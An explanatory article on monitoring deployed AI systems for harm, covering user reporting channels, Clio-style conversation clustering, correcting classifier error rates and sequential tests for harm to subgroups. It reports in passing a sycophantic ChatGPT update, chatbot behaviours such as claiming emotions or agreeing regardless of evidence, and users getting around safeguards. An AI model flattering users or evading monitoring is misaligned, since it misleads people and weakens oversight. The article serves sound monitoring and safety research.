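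Even then, a group of comments about sleep medicine remained. This may be because the researchers kept the ten comments closest to each doctor's average, which would tend to preserve a doctor's favourite subject. A simpler remedy is to show how many people contributed to each group next to the number of comments. An analyst could then see that 67 comments came mainly from one doctor.

The hospital system also sent a survey to everyone who used an AI scribe. The researchers analysed 428 responses from 279 doctors, only 50 of whom used Abridge. Two people separately summarised and labelled each answer, then settled disagreements with a third person's help. Some doctors wrote that the scribe reduced typing mistakes and produced accurate notes. Others described wrong vaccination records and invented diagnoses, symptoms and recommendations about medicines. Since most of these doctors used other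 products, the survey can't confirm how well Abridge performs, but it does make it less likely that the medication errors were limited to one doctor. The survey also collected praise, which error-reporting channels mostly miss.

The 72 comments about medication amount to about one per 700 consultations, but the error rate is unknown because no one knows what share of errors the doctors reported. Dai and colleagues therefore present their findings as signals that safety problems exist, not as estimates of how common they are. The hospital can still act on them, for example by testing how the scribe records instructions for gradually reducing a dose.

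### Who stays silent

The other 415 doctors who used the scribe never commented. They may have been satisfied, or they may have corrected the errors without telling anyone, lacked time to comment, or not known about the comment box. Each explanation would call for a different response, and an administrator can usually find some sign of which one applies.

**Unequal reporting.** Some groups report less than others even when they meet the same problems. This is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the unreported problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to measure it for city services. Once someone has reported a fallen branch, the city knows it is there, so the number of further reports before an inspector arrives indicates how quickly people in that area report problems.

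Suppose ten branches in one neighbourhood lie in the road for a combined 50 days after their first reports, and residents send 25 more reports in that time. That is one report for every two days a branch lies there, so a new branch will probably go unreported for about two days. If residents of another neighbourhood send only 10 more reports over the same combined time, the delay there is about five days. The calculation assumes that residents report at a steady rate for as long as the branch is there.

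Liu and colleagues used records of street trees in New York to estimate how long dangerous trees go unreported. For trees in similar condition, they estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster, though some of these relationships differed in Chicago. A city that responds to reports in the order they arrive will therefore unintentionally serve residents of slower-reporting areas later.

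The method won't work for most chatbots, because a private conversation usually has only one witness and produces no duplicate reports. The pharmacy can instead compare the number of reports per 1,000 conversations between age groups, languages or branches. An unusually low rate could mean that a group reports fewer of the faults it encounters, or that it encounters fewer faults. To find out which, staff can check a random sample of each group's conversations for wrong doses and count how many of the affected customers reported them. If one group reports less, the pharmacy can translate the form, accept reports by telephone or have pharmacists ask at the counter. Statistical methods can also adjust for unequal reporting, but they require further assumptions.

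**Users may not know the channel exists.** Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, so ordinary users probably don't either. Two signs of this problem are complaints to customer service or on social media while the reporting form stays empty, and a sudden rise in reports after the channel is advertised. The pharmacy can link to the form at the end of every conversation and have its staff enter the complaints they hear.

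If many people open the form but few submit it, it is probably too long. The administrator can find the question where people give up, then remove it or fill in the answer automatically. Busy professionals may not open the form at all. For the scribe, the hospital could look for doctors who often correct doses in their notes but never comment. It could then show them a single button when they correct a dose, so they can mark the change as a safety error.

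Fear can keep people from reporting problems. It is a likely cause if staff describe problems in an anonymous survey that they never reported under their own names. The remedies are anonymity and legal protection. Only 3 of the 12 forms that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. US law, for instance, shields health-care providers from civil liability when they voluntarily report problems with drugs to the FDA, according to Gailmard and colleagues. However, the administrator can't ask an anonymous reporter what happened next and will find it harder to recognise a fake report.

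### False reports and paid reports

People have a reason to abuse a reporting channel that can force a company to act. In their proposal for AIR, Dai and colleagues mention "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a product with bad reviews, often over an unrelated grievance. A rival pharmacy or an angry online group could similarly flood the channel with reports of wrong doses.

A coordinated campaign typically produces a sudden burst of nearly identically worded reports, with no matching conversations in the logs. The missing conversations are the strongest sign, because a real fault can also cause a burst of similar reports. For example, complaints about OpenAI's sycophantic update arrived quickly and resembled each other. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood a system, and suggested software that detects similar meanings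 as well as exact copies.

The administrator should group near-identical reports so that staff read them once, but should not delete them, because the number of reports, if they are genuine, is evidence that the problem is spreading. Staff can check a random sample against the logs to see whether they are genuine. An outside administrator without logs can ask for transcripts or contact some of the reporters, and should be more cautious about a burst of anonymous reports that it cannot check.

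Payment can increase the number of reports, but its effect on quality is uncertain. DeVos and colleagues paid participants in their diary study $5 per report, up to $30 each. Twenty-two people submitted 160 reports, and the limit covered at most 132 of them, so at least 28 were unpaid. Some participants evidently had other reasons to continue, although all had volunteered for a study about harmful algorithms and may have been unusually keen.

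Paying for every report rewards quantity. An administrator would notice this if submissions rose while the share that staff could confirm fell, or if many people stopped submitting once they reached the payment limit. Paying only for confirmed problems, as bug bounties do, avoids this but discourages people from reporting something odd that they can't prove. It also gives a company that runs its own scheme a reason to reject valid reports. Many AI bounty programmes exclude subjects such as bias and misinformation, so payment draws reporters' attention away from them.

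One remedy is to have outsiders settle disputes. At the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, participants in an AI testing event submitted reports, and an independent panel ruled on contested ones. Another is to separate paid and unpaid reporting. The pharmacy could pay a small, varied group of customers for their time, regardless of what they find, and keep the public channel unpaid and open to everyone. It would need to count the two groups' reports separately, because the paid group would search harder.

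Reporters may also want to know that someone read their reports. Dai and colleagues suggest publishing summaries of current concerns to encourage others to contribute. These summaries could create a feedback loop in which people report a problem mainly because they have just read about it. If so, the pharmacy would see reports on the published subjects rise soon after each summary, while reports on other subjects stayed level. It could reply privately to each reporter at once and delay the public summary until it has investigated.

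How best to reward reports remains an open problem. Dai and colleagues have begun to model how people decide whether to report, but so far they offer only research questions and simple examples. Until there is better evidence, an administrator who wants to pay for reports should first offer payment to part of the public, then compare the share of that group's reports that are confirmed with the share for everyone else.

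## Measuring use and failure across all interactions

Most customers who get a wrong dose from the pharmacy's assistant will never report it, but the assistant's logs contain their conversations. Staff could read a random sample, but a sample small enough to read will probably miss rare problems, just as testing before release does. Companies with large systems therefore use AI models to read the conversations.

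The two main ways to measure use and failure across all interactions are clustering and classification. Clustering groups similar conversations, which can reveal uses and problems that nobody thought to look for. A classifier checks each conversation for one specified thing, such as a sign that the user is suicidal, and flags those that seem to contain it. Classifiers are more useful than clustering for counting a known problem.

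### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having its staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. **Extracting features.** A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software records simple facts, such as the number of messages.
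2. **Clustering.** Another model converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups answers with similar numbers. A large sample can produce thousands of groups.
3. **Applying minimum sizes.** Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. **Labelling.** A more capable Claude model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
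5. **Checking privacy.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. **Arranging.** Claude sorts the remaining groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse as a map or a tree.

Suppose a father asks the pharmacy's assistant how many teaspoons of a liquid painkiller to give his daughter Emma. The first step might reduce this to "the user wants to convert a child's dose into teaspoons", and the next would group that summary with others about measuring liquid medicines. An analyst could see how large the group is, which languages the customers use and whether the group is growing, but not Emma's name. If the pharmacy also had the model record whether each customer disputed the assistant's answer, the analyst could see whether disputes are unusually common in that group.

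Even a fairly small operator can afford this. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 prices, and the pharmacy has about that many each month.

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised people can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case they found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A reporting form would probably not have revealed this, since the people using Claude were getting what they wanted.

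Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

### How far to trust the groups

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, having chosen the topics in advance. Clio assigned 94% of the conversations to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about troubling subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it assigned 84% correctly. The researchers think part of the drop came from Claude's tendency to avoid discussing such subjects, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the test conversations.

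In a manual check of real conversations, 96% of 200 summaries were accurate, and about 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there. The summaries failed mostly on long conversations, where they sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

These are good results for sorting conversations by topic. Judging whether an answer was wrong or harmful is harder, and the 2024 tests did not cover it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures for groups that describe Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions. (Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights".)

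The appendix also explains how such judgements go wrong. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is nothing to criticise. It may, for example, label a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Researchers can reduce this problem by letting Claude answer that it found nothing notable. The labelling instructions also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a group's title can sound worse than most of the conversations in it.

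Group sizes are not reliable measurements either. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation can belong to only one group, though roughly 10% cover several topics. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using the groups to understand what each category contains. The pharmacy might learn from clustering that customers ask about crushing tablets, then build a classifier to count how often the assistant wrongly tells them to do it.

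Clustering is also poor at finding rare failures. If the pharmacy set a minimum of 50 customers per group, a dangerous mistake that affected 20 people would not appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

The privacy protections cause some of this lost detail. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that a local copy of Clio could leak private medical details from artificial conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described further safeguards it was exploring. In a separate audit, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from results that Anthropic planned to publish, but could not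 identify anyone.

### What companies have published about use

Most published studies of this kind describe what people use AI for. Anthropic's first Economic Index used Clio on about a million conversations from one week and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In 2026 Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with its programming tool, Claude Code.

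In September 2025, OpenAI released what it called the largest study to date of consumer use of ChatGPT. *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that most conversations concern everyday tasks and that the gap between men's and women's use has narrowed. A later series, OpenAI Signals, covers the free and paid plans for individuals. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time.

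These studies count uses rather than failures, but they can show how often people use a system for a given purpose, which individual reports don't. If the pharmacy knows what share of conversations concern children's doses, it can compare that with the share of complaints about those doses.

Such comparisons depend on what is counted. A person who has 100 conversations a week counts once in a total of users and 100 times in a total of conversations. Random samples can also weight conversations differently. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled whole conversations, which gave each one equal weight, and sometimes sampled Claude's replies, which gave long conversations more weight. An operator worried about problems that develop in long conversations would get different answers from the two samples.

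In 2026 Anthropic also let outside research groups design their own studies. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) summarises the early results. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. This suggests that mistakes could often matter, though the figure depends on Claude's judgement of which tasks are consequential.

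The Oxford group found that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, though this does not show which behaviour caused the other. An operator who treats frustration as a sign of failure would therefore count some correct refusals as failures.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

The best-known estimates of a possible harm come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). They cover signs of a mental health crisis and of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

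| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, counting explicit signs only | 0.05%, counting explicit and implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Small percentages can represent many people. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. On that basis, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rows can't be added together because some users appear in more than one. The article also includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure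 for psychosis or mania, although OpenAI counted them separately.

These figures describe the users' condition, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Someone may open ChatGPT because they are already suicidal and receive a good answer. Measuring failure would require the rate at which ChatGPT answered such people badly, but OpenAI reported only the change in that rate. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. A 65% reduction would leave 7% of responses unsatisfactory if the earlier rate was 20%, or 0.7% if it was 2%.

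In OpenAI's tests, the updated model responded as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. The remaining 8% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to provoke bad answers. Clinicians who rated the same responses also sometimes disagreed about which ones were bad. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

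OpenAI does not appear to have published newer figures on how common these signs are. A May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, reports improvements in tests but no new estimates for users. Any new estimates would be hard to compare with the old ones because OpenAI expects its definitions and methods to change.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

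OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimate for a rare event. An example shows why.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives a wrong dose in 0.1% of conversations. The pharmacy builds a classifier that catches 90% of these cases, a figure known as its sensitivity or recall. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations, which is its false positive rate. Among a million conversations, the results would be:

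| | Wrong dose | No wrong dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.59% of conversations, nearly six times the true rate. Only 900 of the 5,895 flags, or about 15%, are correct. Most are wrong despite the low false positive rate because conversations that should not be flagged outnumber those that should by 999 to 1.

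The pharmacy can correct for this if it knows both error rates. The flagged share consists of the real cases that the classifier catches and the harmless conversations that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With the pharmacy's numbers, that is (0.5895% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%), or 0.1%.

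The formula is exact, but the error rates that go into it are estimates. If the pharmacy believed the false positive rate was 0.4% when it was 0.5%, it would calculate a true rate of 0.21%, more than double the correct figure. If it believed the false positive rate was 0.6%, it would calculate a true rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. To measure a false positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, staff would have to check about 76,000 harmless conversations.

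Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If staff read 1,000 flagged conversations and found that 153 contained a wrong dose, they could multiply the flagged share by 15.3% to estimate that 0.09% of all conversations were flagged and contained a wrong dose. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% again gives an estimate of 0.1% for all conversations with a wrong dose. This method doesn't require the false positive rate.

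It does require the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because missed cases are rare. In the example, only about one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contains a wrong dose. The pharmacy could use a second, less strict classifier to select likely misses for staff to read, but staff would still not see cases that both classifiers missed. It could also test the original classifier on conversations where pharmacists had already found errors, but that would overestimate the sensitivity if those errors were more obvious than the rest. OpenAI has said that its system sometimes failed to block content because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

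Flagging errors can also hide or imitate a trend. If the rate of wrong doses doubled to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 0.59% to 0.68%. If the rate of wrong doses stayed at 0.1% but an update to the assistant's wording raised the false positive rate to 0.6%, the flagged share would rise to 0.69%. The pharmacy should therefore measure the flagging error rates again after an update before concluding that the assistant has become worse.

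The same problem could affect OpenAI's figures. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce that number even if no user had either condition. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives, but its announcement doesn't give the error rates or explain whether it corrected for them. The figures are useful as rough estimates, but they are too imprecise for a change from 0.07% to 0.08% of users to be meaningful.

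Companies often use several checks. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that screen messages as they arrive, slower ones that re-examine flagged conversations, and other systems that periodically review the logs. The extra checks can remove many false alarms, but staff still have to deal with the rest. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with disturbing messages.

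### What conversation logs miss

A classifier can count only what someone has defined. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms. A user whose eating disorder worsened after they talked to ChatGPT would not appear in any of OpenAI's three categories unless they also showed one of the listed signs.

Some harms also develop too slowly to detect in one conversation. A single affectionate reply from a chatbot may be harmless, but similar replies every day may damage a lonely person. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose counting risky behaviours by the AI instead of trying to detect the harm itself. They chose eight, including claiming to have emotions, encouraging users to replace human relationships and promising to agree with them whatever the evidence.

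Their best detector first uses a classifier that needs little compute to find suspicious replies, then asks a language model to judge them. On test data labelled by a person, an average of 86% of its flags were right, and it caught 76% of the cases. But the researchers had deliberately included many examples of the behaviours there. The behaviours are rarer in ordinary conversations, so a smaller share of flags would be right, as in the pharmacy example.

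Akpinar and colleagues also ran their detectors on conversations from earlier research and checked some of the flagged replies by hand. They note that this check cannot show how many cases the detectors missed or how common the behaviours are, because nobody checked a representative sample of all replies. In a set of conversations involving delusions, the risky behaviours tended to occur together and persist from one reply to the next, so following them over time may be more informative than counting them one by one.

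An operator can also connect a person's separate conversations. OpenAI's May 2026 update introduced short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Similar records could help with monitoring, but they would require storing more sensitive information about people in crisis.

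Even a complete record of someone's conversations would not show what happened to them afterwards, so researchers also have to follow people outside the chat. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes how OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined research on ChatGPT use with a randomised trial that followed participants over time.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories in their NIST review. Conversation logs are well suited to two of them, checking whether a system works as intended and how people interact with it. They are much less useful for a third, measuring effects on society, which include effects on people who never use the system.

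People also notice failures that automated systems miss, such as the 38.3% of incidents that people reported in a study of generative AI cloud services (Yan and colleagues, 2025). The study could count only detected incidents, so it doesn't show how many both people and automated monitors missed. The share could also be quite different for failures other than cloud service incidents, such as bad medical advice, which a chatbot can give while every server is working normally.

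It makes sense to keep a channel for individual reports, but not to rely on it alone. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) argues that complaints are unlikely to be enough for monitoring health AI, partly because people change how they use a model as they gain experience with it. It also notes that different organisations hold the relevant data. For example, a pharmacy may have a patient's conversation with the AI, while a hospital has the record of that patient's overdose.

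### Who controls the figures

The company that holds the logs usually decides what to measure and what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, because the data can reveal information about their customers to rivals.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot gave outside researchers more freedom than they usually have. Its contracts allowed the company to review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential business information and information that could help people break its rules, and the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. However, the company chose researchers it already had relationships with, ran the analyses itself and inspected every group of conversations before sharing the results. In each study, it altered or removed less than 5% of the groups of conversations, mostly to avoid revealing how users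 had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why.

Anthropic also removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading. That may well have been right, but the researchers could not check the decision against the original conversations. They had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude, because people use Claude differently from the AI in WildChat.

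The pilot also excluded business customers, including companies that build their own products on Claude. If the pharmacy's assistant were one of these products, the data would have included none of its conversations. The public could learn a lot about how people use Claude's own website without learning anything about the assistant that advises them on medicines.

To check a published harm rate, outsiders need to know how the company calculated it, but they don't need to read private conversations. At a minimum, the company should publish the share its classifier flagged, the classifier's error rates and how it measured them, the unit it counted, and which customers it left out. It should also let an independent reviewer check a sample of the classifier's decisions under strict privacy rules, because the error rates the company measured could be wrong.

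## Testing whether one group is harmed more than others

The pharmacy's harm rate is an average over all its customers, so it can look acceptable while one group gets wrong doses far more often than the rest. The logs may not reveal this, because a conversation rarely shows a customer's age or home language, but a reporting form can include questions about both. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) describes a method that uses the answers to find groups that a system harms disproportionately. It works while reports are still arriving, so an administrator doesn't have to wait for a yearly audit.

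### Comparing two shares

The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the affected population. Suppose customers over 75 make up 10% of the pharmacy's 100,000 customers but submit 70 of its 400 reports, or 17.5%. They are over-represented among the reports by a factor of 1.75.

The administrator chooses a factor β and tests whether a group's share of reports is more than β times its share of the population. If older customers make up 10% of the pharmacy's customers and β = 1.5, the pharmacy would look for strong evidence that they submit more than 15% of reports in the long run.

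Groups can overlap. An 80-year-old woman who speaks Spanish belongs to the over-75s, the women, the Spanish speakers and any combination of these that the pharmacy tests. Groups can also be non-demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, and the pharmacy could group customers by the version of the assistant they used.

A high β prevents the test from flagging large groups. No group can submit more than 100% of the reports, so with β = 2 the test can never flag a group that makes up half the population. To find out whether the assistant treats women worse than men, the pharmacy would need a β well below 2.

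### From over-representation to harm

Older customers might submit more reports because the assistant harms them more often or because they complain more readily. A short calculation shows how much of the difference each explanation can account for.

Over-representation is the same thing as a group's reports per person divided by the average for everyone. Older customers submitted 70 reports per 10,000 people and customers overall submitted 40, which again gives 1.75. For any group:

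reports per person = harms per person × reports per harm

Dividing each of the group's figures by the average for the whole population gives:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

The relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the average. Relative reporting is how many reports the group submits per harm, again compared with the average. The pharmacy doesn't know this last number, but it may be willing to assume that it is no higher than some limit, b. If the over-representation is at least β, then:

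relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4. In the pharmacy example, suppose customers overall submit one report for every five wrong doses. Their 400 reports then represent 2,000 wrong doses, or 2 per 100 customers. Suppose also that older customers submit one report for every four wrong doses, which is 1.25 times the average. Their 70 reports then represent 280 wrong doses, or 2.8 per 100 older customers, which is 1.4 times the overall rate.

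With b = 2, the bound falls to 0.875. Because this is below 1, it doesn't establish that the assistant harms older customers more than average. They might submit two reports for every five wrong doses, in which case the same 70 reports would represent 175 wrong doses, or 1.75 per 100, slightly below the average rate.

Mistaken reports also count, so if many older customers complain about correct doses, their number of reports per harm goes up even if they rarely notice the real errors.

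An administrator who can't defend a value of b can instead calculate how much a group would have to over-report to explain an alarm. An alarm at β = 1.75 means that the group is harmed more than average unless it submits at least 1.75 times as many reports per harm as average. People who know the customers can then discuss whether that reporting rate is believable.

The bound does not help when a group files few or no reports, because low reporting can cancel out the extra harm so that the test does not detect it.

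Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the harm rate itself. This requires assuming how often the group's harmed and unharmed members report, each as a multiple of the population's average reporting rate. In their example, β is 1.5, harmed members report at twice the average rate, and unharmed members report at the average rate. The harm rate is then at least (1.5 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1), or 50%.

They call these assumptions generous, but the first one seems far too low for most AI products. Only 0.4% of the pharmacy's customers submit a report, so if a quarter of older customers with a wrong dose do so, they report at 62.5 times the average rate. With the rest of the example unchanged, the lower bound on the harm rate falls from 50% to (1.5 − 1) ÷ (62.5 − 1), or about 0.8%.

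### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Even if older customers submit 10% of reports in the long run, they could submit 4 of the first 15 by chance. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when a pattern is too strong to attribute to chance. The null hypothesis here is that the group's long-run share of reports is no more than β times its share of the population. The administrator rejects the null hypothesis only if the observed reports would be very unlikely under it. The error level is the largest chance of a false alarm that the administrator will accept, such as 10%.

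An ordinary test keeps its stated false alarm rate only if the administrator decides in advance how many reports to collect and tests them once. Monitoring staff want to check whenever a new report arrives, and each check is another opportunity to mistake a chance imbalance for a real difference. Suppose they run a standard two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first positive result. If no real difference exists, they will still get a false alarm about 19% of the time. If they keep checking indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually.

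A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check, which keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm within the set error level, however long the test runs. Staff can therefore check after every report and stop whenever they like.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that an auditor who tests many subgroups at once may flag some of them by chance. With 29 groups and an error level of 10% for each, an administrator could expect up to three false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error level by the number of groups. Each group then has an error level of about 0.34%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, even if the groups overlap.

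Such corrections can also hide real differences. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, notes that testing every group against every other requires very many tests. For 29 groups, it would take 406. Dai and colleagues need only 29 because they compare each group with the whole population.

The administrator has to choose the groups before looking at the reports. If an analyst notices several complaints from Spanish-speaking men in their forties and then tests only that group, the analyst has in effect searched all the groups but corrected for testing only one. *meval* describes this as a common malpractice.

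### Measuring evidence as winnings

The sequential test that did best overall in Dai and colleagues' experiments measures evidence by the winnings from a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from a certain group. The bets are fair if the null hypothesis only just holds. If the gambler gets rich, the null hypothesis is probably false.

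Suppose the group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the bets are fair if the group submits 20% of the reports. The gambler also chooses a stake between 0 and 1. With a stake of 1:

- a report from the group multiplies the money by 1 + (1 − 0.2), or 1.8
- any other report multiplies it by 1 − 0.2, or 0.8

If 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 in such a game to at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups there are 29 gamblers, so the chance that any of them reaches $290 by luck is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. The test therefore flags a group when its gambler reaches $290.

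It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. Each report from the group adds ln 1.8, or 0.588, and any other report adds ln 0.8, which is −0.223. The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln 290, or 5.67. If half of all reports come from the group, the total rises by an average of 0.182 per report, and the alarm takes about 31 reports on average. (The true figure is slightly higher, because the last report usually carries the total past the threshold.)

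A weaker pattern takes much longer to detect:

| Group's real share of reports | Average change per report | Reports until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.182 | About 31 |
| 30% | +0.020 | About 280 |
| 25% | −0.020 | Usually never |
| 20% | −0.061 | A false alarm, with a chance of at most 1 in 290 |

The test fails in the third row. A group with 10% of users and 25% of reports exceeds β = 2, so the test should detect it, but a stake of 1 loses too much on the 75% of reports that come from other users. With a stake of 0.3125, each report from the group would multiply the money by 1.25 and each other report would multiply it by about 0.94, and the alarm would sound after about 770 reports on average.

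Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so the actual test starts it at zero and adjusts it after each report, using only the reports so far. The adjustment method was originally developed for managing investments. Having to adjust the stake makes the test slower at first, but if the reports are independent of each other, it is certain to eventually flag any group that exceeds β.

Correcting for 29 groups also delays the alarm here. With only one group to test, the alarm would sound at ln 10, or 2.30, after about 13 reports instead of 31. The delay grows slowly with the number of groups, and testing 290 groups instead of 29 would add only about 13 reports. On the vaccine reports described below, Dai and colleagues found that the correction made a fairly small difference.

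The researchers also tried a simpler sequential test, the Z-test, which counts the group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a certain margin. The strict version stays within its error level even when there are few reports. An approximate version uses a narrower margin for most groups, but its guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports, so the researchers required a minimum number before it could raise an alarm. In the example where half the reports come from the group, the strict version would need about 56 reports to raise an alarm and the approximate one about 35.

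All of these tests can raise an alarm after very few reports. With a stake of 1, ten in a row from the same group would be enough, so the pharmacy should remove fake and duplicate reports before counting.

### Replaying the vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues used real reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to find out how soon their tests would have identified young men as the group most at risk of myocarditis, or heart inflammation, after COVID-19 vaccination. VAERS, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA run jointly, collects voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health-care professionals.

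They selected the reports that listed myocarditis, put them in the order they had arrived, and compared 29 groups defined by age, sex or both. Government data on vaccine coverage supplied each group's share of the vaccinated population. The error level was 10%. These are the points at which each test flagged men aged 18 to 29, counting reports about everyone:

| β | Betting test | Strict Z-test | Approximate Z-test |
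|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 69 (28 March) | 34 (22 February) |
| 2.5 | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) | 49 (10 March) |
| 3 | 80 (5 April) | 111 (20 April) | 70 (30 March) |

The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later. With β = 2, the betting test flagged them on 8 May, after 241 reports, and the strict Z-test on 30 May, after 530. US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May, so the betting test must have relied mainly on reports about 16- and 17-year-olds.

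According to the National Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025), VAERS produced the first US alerts about myocarditis in May 2021. In CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021), safety experts said on 17 May that the cases were mostly mild and seemed to occur mainly in adolescents and young adults and more often in males, but that the rate of reports was no higher than CDC would normally expect. The betting test would have flagged young men almost eight weeks earlier.

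That comparison makes the test look better than it is, because someone first had to choose myocarditis as the harm to test for. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that doctors' accounts of individual cases could have prompted the analysis. Such accounts were available. According to the National Academies, Israel's health ministry began actively monitoring for myocarditis in February 2021, after reports from health-care providers. In the United States, the first signal came from referrals of military patients. Doctors diagnosed myocarditis in 23 military men between January and April, a period in which the armed forces gave 2.8 million doses. Dai and colleagues are therefore right to say only, in their proposal for AIR, that analysing VAERS by group could have *confirmed* more quickly who was at risk.

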